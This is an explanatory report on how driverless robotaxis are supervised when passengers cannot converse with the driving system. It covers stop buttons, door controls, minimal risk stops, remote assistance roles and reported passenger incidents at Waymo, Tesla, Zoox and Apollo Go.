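# Supervising driverless vehicles that cannot talk with their passengers

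## What does it mean for a vehicle to carry people it cannot talk with?

Driverless passenger transport carries people in vehicles with no driver or other staff on board. Robotaxis, which are ride-hailing cars, are the best-known kind, but some metro trains and a few aircraft also work this way. In a robotaxi, the driver is replaced by an automated driving system, the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) reports that by January 2026 companies were running robotaxi services in the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. One of them, Baidu's Apollo Go, had given 17 million rides by November 2025. Passengers in these cars can usually press a button or call a member of staff, but they cannot hold a conversation with the system that drives. Someone still needs to spot trouble and deal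 with it, but it is not obvious who does. It may be the passenger, staff in a distant control room or the machine itself, and in some cases no one does.

### What a taxi driver does besides driving

Halfway through an ordinary taxi ride across a city, the traffic stops, and the driver tells the passenger that there has been a crash ahead and another road will be quicker. Later the driver sees in the mirror that the passenger has gone pale, and asks whether to pull over. Near the destination a delivery van blocks the lane, so the driver checks that the road is clear and crosses a solid line to get past. The passenger says "just here is fine", and the driver stops twenty metres short of the address.

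In *Automated Passenger Services*, Knightley and Avis (2024) of TRL, a British transport research company, tried to list everything that bus, coach and private-hire drivers do for passengers besides driving. They drew on published papers, two roundtables and ten interviews, and identified 66 roles, 25 of which involve detecting something and 41 doing something. They judged that, with no staff on board, 24 of the roles could be filled with relative ease, 21 with some difficulties, 15 with serious difficulties, and six not at all at present.

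One of those six is recognising that the vehicle needs to stop because of something happening inside or outside it, such as a fire, a fight, nausea, or a child separated from the responsible adult. Knightley and Avis rate recognising a medical emergency slightly better, because cameras with recognition software might detect some cases, though less visible ones would be harder. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement. Image recognition has improved since 2024, so some of the ratings may now be too pessimistic.

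The four things the driver did in the example end up in different places once the driver has gone:

- **"Stop here."** The request moves to an app or a button, and some of its flexibility disappears. The riders whom Deng and He interviewed in China complained about fixed pick-up and drop-off points.
- **Explaining a delay.** This moves to a screen or to remote staff. The same riders described gaps in what they could learn about timing and about what the car was doing.
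- **Noticing illness.** This disappears unless the passenger reports it, or unless staff or software are watching the cabin.
- **Letting a rule give way.** This moves to the software's own rules, or to remote staff if the system asks for help. Riders found the cars over-cautious.

Deng and He's evidence comes from 18 interviews and 22 rides of their own. All the interviewees were between 19 and 29, so the study reveals little about older passengers. But it does show that people who use the service, and often like it, notice the missing tasks.

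In emergencies, most of the driver's work passes to the passenger. For the UK Department for Transport's *User requirements to enable passengers of automated passenger services* (2025), researchers put 91 people in a virtual-reality self-driving taxi and ran them through scenes such as a collision, a fire with jammed doors, and a fellow passenger falling ill. They then worked out who has to do each task. In an ordinary taxi, the driver recognises the problem, judges how bad it is, decides what to do, works the controls, calls the emergency services and deals with the aftermath. Without a driver, the passenger has to do all of this, with whatever help the vehicle or the operator provides. The scenes lasted only 10 to 15 seconds and participants talked through what they would do, so the study is better evidence of which tasks exist than of how well people would perform them.

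*Compensating for the Absence of a Required Accompanying Person* (2022) looked at published designs for driverless vehicles and found that they automated driving but mostly left out the supporting tasks of an accompanying person. German taxi drivers interviewed by Pakusch, Boden and colleagues (2021) thought that automated cars could take over the driving on standard trips, but that helping passengers would be harder to automate. The drivers have an obvious interest in that answer, but it agrees with the 2022 findings.

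### Supervision and the three links

To supervise a vehicle, a person must be able to notice that something is wrong, understand it, and change what the machine does in time. This account is fairly close to the one in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when risk calls for it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues add that people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is needed and have the control to carry it out.

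*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) divides the requirement into four conditions:

- causal power: some available action would avert the risk
- epistemic access: the person knows that the risk is imminent and which action would help
- self-control: the person can actually perform the action
- fitting intentions: the person wants to avert the risk

An operator can select and train its staff for self-control and good intentions, but it cannot do that with passengers, who may be asleep, drunk or panicking, and who occasionally want to cause trouble.

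A taxi driver has all three abilities at once, so information hardly has to travel. In a driverless vehicle the abilities are spread over the passenger, the remote staff and the driving system, and supervision then depends on the connections between them. There are three:

- The **passenger-vehicle link** is any means by which the passenger and the driving system inform or instruct each other directly, such as a screen or a stop button.
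- The **passenger-staff link** is the voice, text or video connection between the passenger and the operator's remote staff.
- The **staff-vehicle link** is the data connection through which remote staff see the vehicle's situation and influence its driving.

Each can be absent from the design, work in one direction only, work too slowly, or fail during a trip. The losses differ:

| Link | Missing | One-way | Slow | Broken during the trip |
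|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger-vehicle | Every request and every explanation has to go through staff | The passenger reads on a screen that the car is heading to the wrong place, and cannot correct it | The car passes the spot before the request takes effect | A frozen screen shows old information as if it were current |
| Passenger-staff | Staff learn nothing that the sensors do not pick up | Staff see the cabin but cannot give advice, or a recording plays and nobody hears the reply | Advice arrives after the passenger has already acted | The passenger calls and gets no answer |
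| Staff-vehicle | Staff can reassure the passenger but cannot affect the driving | Staff watch a problem develop and cannot send an instruction | Staff answer a question about a scene that has since changed | The vehicle has only its own stopping routine left |

The passenger-staff and staff-vehicle links may share a mobile network, in which case a single failure cuts both. Even when passengers can easily talk with staff, a poor staff-vehicle link may leave a kind, well-informed staff member unable to move the car.

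In the strict case, a vehicle that "cannot talk with" its passengers has no channel to them at all, either directly or through staff. In the common case, passengers have buttons, an app and a phone line, but no dialogue with the driving system in which either side could ask what the other meant and correct a misunderstanding. A stop button does not allow this, because it sends the same signal whether the passenger feels sick or smells smoke. Commercial robotaxis normally belong to the common case, but a trip can become the strict case partway through if the passenger loses consciousness or if calls go unanswered, as they did during an outage in Wuhan.

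### Level 4, stopping, and help from a distance

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. The boundary that matters for a passenger is between Levels 3 and 4. Up to Level 3, a person has to drive or be ready to take over. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped district and reasonable weather, and has to stop safely by itself if it cannot continue. The occupant does not have to take over, and the Department for Transport describes such a service as treating the occupant "purely as a user".

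The passenger is not a supervisor as Gaube and colleagues use the term, because an organisation has to assign supervisors their role and train them for it. A passenger may be the first to notice a problem, but has neither the role nor the training. Gaube and colleagues also warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it, and the list of emergency tasks from the British study comes uncomfortably close to that.

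When a Level 4 system cannot continue, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, quote J3016's definition of this as "a stable, stopped condition" intended to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The driving that leads to this state is the minimal risk manoeuvre. The risk is minimal only in a relative sense, and Brettin and colleagues point out that it can still be higher than people would accept. In earlier simulations, several of them examined a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under their assumptions, that fallback counted as unsafe. The definition also covers only crash risk, so a car parked at the kerb meets it even if the passenger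 is having a heart attack.

A person elsewhere can help a stuck vehicle through remote assistance or remote driving, but researchers have used these terms inconsistently. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) compares existing definitions and proposes distinguishing the two by the stage of driving at which the vehicle uses the remote person's input. The paper divides a driving system's work into three stages. In the "sense" stage, the system detects and classifies its surroundings; in "plan", it chooses a manoeuvre and a path; and in "act", it steers, brakes and accelerates.

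If the vehicle uses a distant person's input only for sensing or planning, this is remote assistance. The person supplies information or advice while the automated driving system keeps driving. If the input goes directly to the controllers or actuators, the person is driving remotely. The distinction doesn't depend on the operator's equipment. Shi and colleagues give the example of a car that stops for what may be only a shadow on the road. An operator could turn a steering wheel to show whether to go around it or over it, and this would still be assistance as long as the vehicle uses the movement as input to its planning and does the steering itself. A third term in the literature, remote intervention, covers orders such as starting a safe stop or switching the system off, but Shi and colleagues count deactivating a faulty vehicle as assistance.

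A remote driver has to watch the vehicle all the time, because that is part of driving. A remote assistant steps in when the system asks for help or when the assistant sees that it is needed. Shi and colleagues do not consider continuous monitoring mandatory as long as the vehicle stays within the conditions its system can handle, so nobody may be watching a given car for much of an uneventful trip.

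Remote help can also take a vehicle somewhere it could not have gone alone. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that reaches roadworks outside the conditions it was designed for and requests guidance from a remote operator. If the connection deteriorates halfway through, the operator loses control, and the automated driving system is left where it was not designed to work, perhaps not even to stop properly. They would permit remote operation only where the vehicle can still reach an adequate minimal risk condition without the connection.

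### The oversight gap

The gap in oversight is that a passenger may know what is wrong but have little control over the vehicle, while the people and software that control it may not have that information.

How much this matters depends on time. Supervision works if the following holds:

*time to notice + time to pass the information on + time to understand it + time to act < time until harm*

In a taxi, the second term is about as long as it takes to say "stop, please". In a robotaxi, it can include the time a passenger spends waiting for an answer and explaining the situation, and the time a staff member takes to find the right vehicle on a screen. The fourth term also grows, since under remote assistance the system must process the advice before acting on it. These delays matter little after a wrong turning, when several minutes are available, but smoke in the cabin leaves far less time.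 British law gives a licensed operator general responsibility for detecting problems during a self-driving taxi journey, but the operator still needs a way to learn about them.

Passengers also lack information that the driving system has. They may not know why the car has stopped or whether it is about to move off, so they may open the door at a bad moment. People standing beside the car can lack this information too. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of driverless cars that stopped in the wrong place. In several, police officers could not get a stationary vehicle to move without going through remote staff. That extra step took time, even though the officers were trained and knew what needed to happen.

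Taxi passengers can also have little power, since drivers may ignore their requests and some drivers are themselves dangerous. Some of the riders Deng and He interviewed felt safer in a robotaxi for similar reasons, citing its cautious, law-abiding driving and the lower risk of conflict with a driver, while others were anxious about having less control. The comparison with taxis is fair for hazards on the road, which the vehicle's sensors cover and where the passenger's opinion may add nothing. It is much weaker for events in the cabin and for what the passenger wants, where Knightley and Avis also found some of the roles hardest to replace.

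Research on remote operation has only partly addressed communication with passengers. Shi and colleagues exclude it from their framework, which covers only the control of the vehicle's motion. They treat passenger input as an external source of information, alongside the weather, and leave open whether and how operators should tell passengers that a remote person is affecting their journey.

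## Can a passenger stop the vehicle, and is stopping safe?

A robotaxi passenger cannot drive, but can usually ask for a stop, call for help and open a door. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, describes its controls in *In-car features*, and the Fort Worth Star-Telegram published Waymo's explanation of how the doors open. The other two American services discussed here are Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, and Amazon's Zoox. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) and Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) describe their controls.

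| | Waymo | Tesla Cybercab | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a stop | "Pull over" in the app or on the in-car screen | "Pull Over" in the app or on the screen, or a Stop button on the ceiling | "Pull Over" on the screen, or a call to staff |
| Call the operator | Screen or app | Screen or phone | Button above the seats, screen, phone or, in some cities, app |
| Open a door | Pull the inside handle twice | Screen, or a lever on the door | Screen once the car has parked, or an emergency handle |

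The Cybercab's Stop button requests a pull-over, ends the ride and connects the passenger with support staff. To stop the car in its lane, the passenger has to pull the door lever all the way up, which also releases the door. A light pull has no effect on the ride, and at highway speed even a full pull may only start a pull-over. Tesla's guide is inconsistent about when to press the Stop button. One page reserves it for emergencies, and another lists it among the ways to end a ride when "the situation is not immediately dangerous".

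When a passenger in a Zoox vehicle presses Pull Over, the car pulls over only after support staff confirm the request with the riders over the car's audio. The emergency button above the seats calls the same staff, not the emergency services.

Most passenger accounts of Baidu's Apollo Go come from an outage in Wuhan, so they cover calls for help better than ordinary stops. An Associated Press story in The Republic describes a passenger who pressed an SOS button and later opened the door and got out. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that another passenger repeatedly called a number shown on the rear-seat screen.

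The companies also disagree about what passengers should do once the car has stopped. After a collision, Waymo advises riders to stay in the car with their seat belts on unless they urgently need to get out. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* advises them to leave the car and move to a safe area if they can do so safely. Either could be right, depending on whether the greater danger is inside the car or from traffic outside it.

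### From the button press to the halt

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019) is an industry proposal for what a ride-hailing car should do when a passenger asks for an emergency stop. The consortium had in mind events such as a fire in the cabin, violence between passengers or a bridge collapse. Its recommendations amount to this sequence:

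1. The passenger operates the control, which might need two separate motions to prevent accidental use.
2. The car responds immediately, by slowing down or with a spoken message that it is about to stop.
3. The driving system, which keeps track of the traffic throughout, looks for an immediately available stopping place outside the moving lanes.
4. If it finds one, it stops there. Otherwise it makes a controlled stop in its own lane.
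5. The car may switch on its hazard lights and stay where it is until someone with authority, such as the operator, lets it continue. It could also warn passengers that vehicles may be passing nearby.

The consortium left open whether passengers should be able to cancel a stop. Waymo lets them cancel an ordinary pull-over.

In the last step, the car waits for permission so that it doesn't move off again too early. Tandon and colleagues list a 2022 case in which San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car for driving at night without headlights, and it briefly moved forward after the officer had walked away. In 2021 a Waymo in Chandler, Arizona, received incorrect guidance and had trouble resuming its route. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies automated vehicles at the University of South Carolina, told ABC17 News he was surprised that nobody had commanded the car to stay put so that roadside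 staff could take over. But if the car must wait for permission, a passenger who has stopped it may be unable to start it again.

Designers have several reasons to make the button request a stop instead of braking the vehicle directly. One is that passengers may misuse or abuse it. The consortium distinguishes misuse, which comes from misunderstanding the system, from abuse, which is deliberate. For example, a passenger might mistake the emergency stop for the ordinary way to get out early. If the button braked the vehicle directly, either misuse or abuse could affect the traffic behind.

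The car behind is another reason. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h and the first brakes hard. If the second brakes equally hard, it needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers before its driver reacts:

*minimum gap = speed × reaction time*

A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in under two seconds and 12 metres. A driver behind it with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds travels about 21 metres before braking. If that driver is following one second behind, the gap is only 14 metres and the cars will collide. Braking at 2 m/s² gives the driver behind more time, but the passenger has to wait about seven seconds for the vehicle to stop, and it travels 48 metres.

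The passenger also has a poor view of where the car will stop. It may stop in a tunnel, on a level crossing or on the blind side of a bend, and two of the four passengers in a full Zoox face backwards. The driving system has a map and sensors that cover the road in every direction, but those sensors may not detect the smoke that made the passenger press the button.

The industry has not settled how much control passengers should have. The 2019 consortium wanted every commercial ride-hailing vehicle to have an emergency stop that is always available to passengers. A year later, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Passenger-Initiated Emergency Trip Interruption* (2020) recommended an emergency stop, an emergency call, or both, so a car with only a call button would comply. The AVSC acknowledged the lack of industry consensus. Its director, quoted by ANSI (2020),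 the American standards institute, compared the controls to a lift's emergency stop and call buttons. The comparison explains the idea well but leaves out the risk that other traffic will hit a stopped car from behind.

### Passengers who could not stop the car

On 9 December 2024, Mike Johns was on his way to Phoenix airport in a Waymo when it began to circle a car park. It went round eight times, according to *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* (Lake, 2025). A support agent, alerted to a possible routing problem, spoke to him over the car's speakers. Johns said he had his seat belt on and could not get out. The agent could not control the car but was "trying to pull it over", and told him to use the app. *Waymo Robotaxi Glitch Drives Passenger in Dizzying Loop* (Autobody News) reports that the agent directed him to the app's "My Trips" feature, which did not end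 the circling.

Johns thought the problem lasted five to seven minutes. Fox LA's *Waymo passenger almost misses flight after car drives in circles* reports that Waymo put the delay at just over five minutes, and said its support team had stopped the circling and a software update had since dealt with the fault. It is unclear whether Johns tried the pull-over control. He had noticed the fault at once, and the agent knew about it too, so the time was spent getting the car to do something different. At car-park speed, the delay nearly made him miss his flight, but on a faster road it could have done more harm.

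Something similar happened to Dan Burkland in Austin the following summer, on his sixteenth Tesla robotaxi ride. Dnistran (2025), in *A Tesla Robotaxi Kept Driving In Circles, Stumped By A Parking Lot*, reports that cones had closed the usual exit from a car park. The temporary way out was through the entrance, against the road markings, and the car kept looping. Burkland called support on the sixth loop. The first agent said the car seemed to be "failing to make progress". A lap later, a second agent joined and stopped the car. About a minute later, it crept forward at one or two miles per hour, and it took five to six minutes to return to normal driving.

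This car, a Model Y, had a Tesla safety monitor in the front passenger seat, but the monitor did nothing to end the looping, and the customer called support. Dnistran does not explain why the monitor did nothing, so it is unclear whether the monitor lacked a suitable control or left the matter to support.

Elliot Slade had much less time when he and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo on a freeway south of San Francisco in 2026, and it entered a closed construction lane and accelerated. In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, Slade says this lasted roughly 20 seconds, at about 70 miles per hour, and no one was picking up. A car at that speed covers more than 600 metres in 20 seconds. By the time a Waymo representative came on the line, the car had left the freeway and pulled over on a residential street.

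The speed and timings are Slade's estimates, but even a much quicker answer would probably have come too late. A stop request might have reached the driving system in time, but the system would then have had to find a stopping place in a lane it had already misread. Waymo paused its freeway service to work on the software. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California regulators barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways that November, and that the company suspended interstate driving nationwide.

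### Passengers who needed the car to move

In April 2025 a video circulated of Becky Navarro and her companions in an Austin Waymo that had stopped in a traffic lane beneath the MoPac expressway. According to Wilkins, in *Passengers Alarmed as Self-Driving Car Kidnaps Them, Refuses to Let Them Exit*, other drivers were honking, and the passengers asked the support agent to move the car. The agent replied, "we don't have a way to just physically move the cars". Meanwhile the screen displayed an instruction to get out, and a recorded voice announced "vehicle approaching" each time another car went by.

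Navarro and Waymo disagree about how the car got there and whether the passengers could leave. Navarro said the car would not let them out and the doors unlocked only after she mentioned TikTok. Waymo replied that riders can always pause the trip and open the door by pulling the handle twice, and that the passengers had pressed "pull over" themselves, according to DM News' *Driverless Waymo Taxi Traps Passengers on Austin Highway, Raising Safety Concerns*.

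If Waymo is right, the stop control worked, but the car stopped in a bad place. If Navarro is right, the car stopped there without any input from the passengers. In both versions they were sitting in a live lane, and a stop button could not help because the car had already stopped. They needed it to go another hundred metres, and neither they nor the agent could make it move. Even if the door was unlocked the whole time, getting out meant stepping into traffic.

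The same limit can apply when nothing is wrong with the car, as a harassment case in San Francisco shows. In September 2024, a woman named Amina was in a Waymo at a red light when a man stepped in front of it. He left and came back with a second man, the local broadcaster KQED reported. They demanded her phone number, and the car could not move while they stood in its way. She called support, and the operator told her staff had seen what was happening through the cameras. She filmed the men and, by her account, it lasted a few minutes. She later said she had felt "powerless", according to Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*.

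Amina and the staff both knew what was wrong. A stop button would have been useless to her because the car was already stationary and, at least as far as collisions were concerned, behaving correctly. Waymo listed the options for riders in her position: calling the police through the app, speaking to support, changing the destination, adding a stop or pulling over. However, changing the destination does not help when someone is standing in front of the car.

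A moving car can also make it harder for a passenger to get help. TechSpot, drawing on interviews by the *Washington Post*, describes a passenger named Stephanie who was travelling home with her sister when a car full of young men started following them. She called 911, and the dispatcher said that officers could not be sent to a moving vehicle. To get help from the police she would have had to stop, which would also have let the men catch up. Waymo has told riders who feel threatened that the car may remain stationary until the police arrive. That seems sensible if the threat is another passenger, but much less so if it is outside the car.

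Jalopnik objects that passengers could use a "go" button to order the car to do something illegal. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer whom TechSpot cites, also sees limits to what companies can program a car to do when escaping would break traffic law. In Amina's case, pressing the button would have told the car to drive at two people. A taxi driver might have reversed or edged round them, but might also have hurt somebody. The car stops for pedestrians to protect them, so any pedestrian can keep it from moving.

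Waymo called such situations "exceedingly rare" and pointed out that it was giving about 100,000 rides a week. The claim may well be true, but the company published no count to check it against. At 100,000 rides a week, an event that occurs once in a million rides would happen about every ten weeks.

### Is a stopped vehicle a safe one?

The minimal risk condition is based on the idea that a stationary vehicle is less likely to crash. *When Stopping Fails*, by Tandon and colleagues, accepts that stopping and waiting is best when the vehicle has a mechanical fault or a degraded sensor. But it disputes the further assumption that everyone else can adapt to a stopped vehicle. An ambulance crew in a narrow street may not be able to.

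To support this, they compiled a table of 11 incidents from between 2022 and 2026, using news reports, a hearing in the California legislature and documents from San Francisco. They sorted them by the part of the driving system that seems to have fallen short. The three categories correspond closely to the "sense", "plan" and "act" stages of Shi and colleagues:

- **Perception:** cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires.
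- **Planning:** during severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over as intended but partly blocked traffic, including a ramp.
- **Control:** in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the narrow streets.

The division is useful because it separates faults that need different repairs. The cars in Austin had information about the weather but parked in the wrong places, so a better detector would not have helped. But seven of the 11 incidents have two labels, and public accounts rarely give the cause. A car that blocks a fire engine may have failed to recognise it, or may have recognised it but found no way to clear the road.

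Some of the cases fit the paper's title badly. One involves a delivery robot, and in another a car drove away from police officers. In the most serious case, in San Francisco in 2023, a driverless car dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit. Tandon and colleagues blame a sudden stop for making the harm worse, but the car was moving when it dragged the pedestrian. If anything, the case shows the danger of continuing to a better stopping place when the car should stay where it is.

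Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently, but they hope the sample represents the problems people have in dealing with these vehicles. There is little reason to expect that it does, because a car that stops for ten seconds and drives on does not make the news. The table shows that stopping can cause several kinds of trouble, but not how often, because it doesn't include the total number of stops.

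Stopping a car removes the kinetic energy it would bring to a collision with a wall or a pedestrian. That energy is ½*mv*², so even halving the speed removes three quarters of it. If the driving system has lost track of its surroundings, stopping also ends the risk that it will drive into something.

This argument is strongest on slow streets. Where traffic is moving at 100 km/h, a car that stops in its lane raises its closing speed with the vehicle behind from roughly zero to 100 km/h. The energy in that crash comes from the other vehicle, but the robotaxi's passengers are still exposed to the impact. In simulations by Brettin and colleagues, braking in a straight line after a lost connection counted as unsafe, which suggests that stopping is not always safe on city streets either.

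A second reply is that most stops do little harm, and some of the critics' own examples support this. Tandon and colleagues open with a Waymo that obstructed an ambulance after a fatal shooting in Austin in March 2026. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), a spokesperson for the ambulance service said the car "did briefly interfere with access for one ambulance". An officer moved it, and there was no significant effect on patient care. About a dozen Waymos got stuck in San Francisco after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, some for so long that their batteries ran out. No injuries were reported, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, though one of the cars caught fire after driving over fireworks.

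These outcomes are somewhat reassuring, but they depended on an officer who knew the procedure and an ambulance that had time to wait. According to SlashGear, Waymo claims that its cars have fewer serious injury crashes than average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. If that is right, their driving may still be safer overall than human driving, even with the stops included. But the comparison is Waymo's own, and crash figures don't count a delayed ambulance or a passenger stranded with two hostile men outside.

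Most stops are plausibly harmless, but nobody has yet published a rate that shows it. Better data would settle much of this question. In 2023, San Francisco's transport agency said that no regulator required companies to report cars that obstructed traffic or created hazards, according to InsideEVs' *Five Waymo Robotaxis Blocked SF Traffic Because Of Heavy Fog*.

Tandon and colleagues would like cars to take instructions from people at the scene. They cite a system that correctly interpreted traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to do so, though only in controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures. Operating on real roads has been harder. Waymo's November 2026 recall covered closed freeway lanes and junctions where people were directing traffic by hand. For spoken requests such as "pull over here", Tandon and colleagues suggest that the system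 first check whether the instruction is feasible, lawful and safe. Passengers could then ask to stop at a particular place, but the software would still decide whether to comply.

### Design choices and their costs

A physical button is easy to find in smoke or darkness, and a passenger can press it without unlocking a phone. It is also easy to press by mistake. When the accessibility company Evinced tested a Zoox with a blind rider, the only Braille in the cabin was on the emergency call button, and she activated it while trying to read the label. A control that needs two motions would reduce such accidents but would be harder to use for people with limited use of their hands. The 2019 consortium noted that some passengers might be unable to operate the control.

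Touch-screen controls cost little to add or change, but they are harder to find under stress. Waymo's help page lists the pull-over option under the cabin preferences, alongside temperature and legroom, although Waymo has also described a version with the button directly on the passenger screen. According to ANSI's summary of the 2020 recommendations, emergency controls should be noticeably different from ordinary trip changes, and a menu item does not really meet that requirement. The German service MOIA, which was still testing with safety drivers on board, put a support button and a red SOS/Stop button side by side above the seat. MOIA's *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center* also warns that misuse may lead to exclusion from the tests. That should discourage pranks, but it may also discourage a nervous passenger who is unsure whether the situation is serious enough.

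Whether the car should stop immediately or look for a safe place depends on the reason for stopping. Someone who feels sick can usually wait for the next kerb. If there is a fire in the cabin, the passenger may prefer to stop in the lane and block it rather than spend another 30 seconds inside. Tesla offers both kinds of stop, through the button and the lever, but the lever also releases a door while the car may still be moving. Two clearly marked controls would avoid releasing the door, as long as passengers could remember which was which. Zoox's confirmation call lets staff ask what is wrong and then choose the type of stop, but the call takes time, and Zoox warns that there may be a short delay in connecting calls from the car.

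The problem is hardest with doors, and trains with emergency handles have it too. A door that always opens from inside lets people escape without anyone's permission, but it also lets them step in front of a lorry. GDN Online reports that the doors of stalled Apollo Go cars in Wuhan could be opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out because of heavy traffic. With sliding doors, passengers still have to walk away from the car, but part of the danger is removed because the doors do not swing into the next lane. Zoox (2025) advertises its doors on this basis, and Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that Apollo Go changed from swinging to sliding rear doors between its fifth and sixth generations of vehicle.

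Zoox controls its doors most tightly. For pick-ups and drop-offs on the road, only the kerbside doors open. In an emergency, passengers should first try the touch screen, then call support, and use the emergency handle only if staff tell them to or cannot be reached. This order protects people from traffic, which is probably the more common danger, but following it in a burning car would mean trying the screen and calling support before using the handle. The Cybercab's mechanical lever works without electrical power or a call. However, Tesla warns that pulling it may shatter the glass if the car has no power and the windows are closed, so passengers should turn their heads away first.

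## What can remote staff see, say and do?

Many of a robotaxi's emergency controls start a conversation with the operator's staff. These staff have different jobs, and the person who can hear the passenger often cannot help the car. Much of the public evidence about them comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. In February 2026 he sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the findings in March as *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) and released the companies' letters at the same time.

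Aurora runs driverless lorries, so it has no passengers to talk to. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared the company's remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. The other six companies develop or operate vehicles that carry people. The letters are better evidence of how the companies designed these jobs than of how well staff do them.

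### Four jobs

Waymo divides the work most clearly. Its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which contains its passenger safety plan for California's regulators, describes separate teams for passengers, the driving system and incidents. Waymo largely avoids a further job, remote driving.

| Job | Deals with | Can affect the car by |
|---|---|---|
| Rider support | Passengers | Ending the trip, so that the car pulls over |
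| Remote assistance | The driving system | Answering its questions and suggesting lanes or paths |
| Incident response | Police, fire crews, passengers, towing firms | Giving advice, or authorising an officer to drive the car |
| Remote driving | The car's controls | Steering, braking or accelerating from a distance |

According to the plan, rider support typically answers calls and chats within 60 seconds. Agents can also start the conversation, for example when a passenger has not fastened a seat belt. If they learn of a possible crime in the car, they end the trip and call 911. The incident team, which Waymo calls Event Response, deals with collisions and can speak to police officers through the car's speakers or over a hotline. A roadside crew goes to the car if nobody can solve the problem remotely.

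Other companies set different limits. According to Tesla's letter, the same remote operators talk with riders over two-way audio and send commands to the car. They can move it a short way forwards or backwards, lock or unlock the doors, restart its systems and change the destination. Motional's remote assistants see only what the outside cameras and sensors pick up, and cannot access cabin cameras or sound. This is better for passengers' privacy, but a passenger who can see what is causing the car trouble cannot tell the remote assistant.

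Zoox is less clear. It wrote that its remote assistants receive what the driving system "sees, hears", but did not say whether this includes voices in the cabin. The phrase may refer only to sounds such as sirens, which outside microphones can pick up.

This division of work may explain why neither the agent who spoke to Mike Johns nor the one who spoke to Becky Navarro's group could control the car. Both sound like rider support agents, whose main power over the driving is to end the trip. Specialisation helps because someone who is good at calming frightened passengers need not also know how to read a sensor image. But whatever the passenger says must then reach a second person before it can affect the car.

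### From question to answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) uses roadworks to illustrate how remote assistance works. Together with the company's letter to Markey, it gives this sequence:

1. The car approaches cones in an unusual pattern. The driving system is unsure which lane they close and sends a question. Meanwhile it keeps driving, or stops if that is safer.
2. Waymo's software assigns the question to a free agent who has passed a test for that type of request.
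3. The agent looks at live pictures from the outside cameras and at a 3D model of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the pictures.
4. The agent replies by naming the closed lane, asking the car to use a particular lane or proposing a path.
5. The driving system checks the reply against its current sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The agent becomes available for the next question, which may come from a different car.

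In one example, a remote assistant suggested a path and the car waited for a cyclist to pass before taking it.

Suppose the passenger sees a worker waving traffic into the left-hand lane and mentions it aloud. At step 1, nobody hears this unless the passenger has called rider support. At steps 2 to 4, the assistant is studying the street. Some of Waymo's remote assistants can presumably see inside the car, since they check whether cars are occupied or clean, but Waymo describes the cabin's two-way audio as a connection to rider support. If the passenger has called, a support agent hears about the worker and has to tell the assistant. At step 5, the software uses the assistant's reply and its own sensor data, so the passenger's observation counts only if the assistant's reply reflects it.

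Event Response is a partial exception because its agents are trained in both remote assistance and rider support. At Tesla, a single operator could hear the passenger and act on what they heard. However, Tesla says its staff use the audio when a rider requests help, so the passenger would still have to call.

Waymo says its agents answer the driving system's questions in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the system resolves most of them before an agent replies. But the average gives little information about the slowest answers, which matter most to a passenger stopped in a live traffic lane.

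### What the companies disclosed

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any one time, including the Event Response team, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). With a fleet of 3,000 cars, that is about one assistant for every 43 cars. The count excludes rider support staff, whose number Waymo did not give. The ratio is less alarming because the assistants do not watch the cars continuously and each exchange is short, but it depends on the cars sending their questions at different times.

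About half of the assistants work in two cities in the Philippines. According to a press release from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed at a Senate hearing that the company used overseas staff, the day after Markey sent his letters. Members of both parties objected. Carter (2026), a Republican congressman, asked the Secretary of Transportation to investigate the practice. In his report, Markey criticises the longer delay, the exposure to foreign data laws and the use of staff with Philippine rather than American driving licences.

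Waymo replied that these staff have clean driving records, good English and training in the road rules where the cars drive, and that its American team handles the most complex events. It also argued that network routing affects delay more than distance does, since its two American centres have the same delay despite being over 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office pointed out that the overseas delay is still two-thirds longer.

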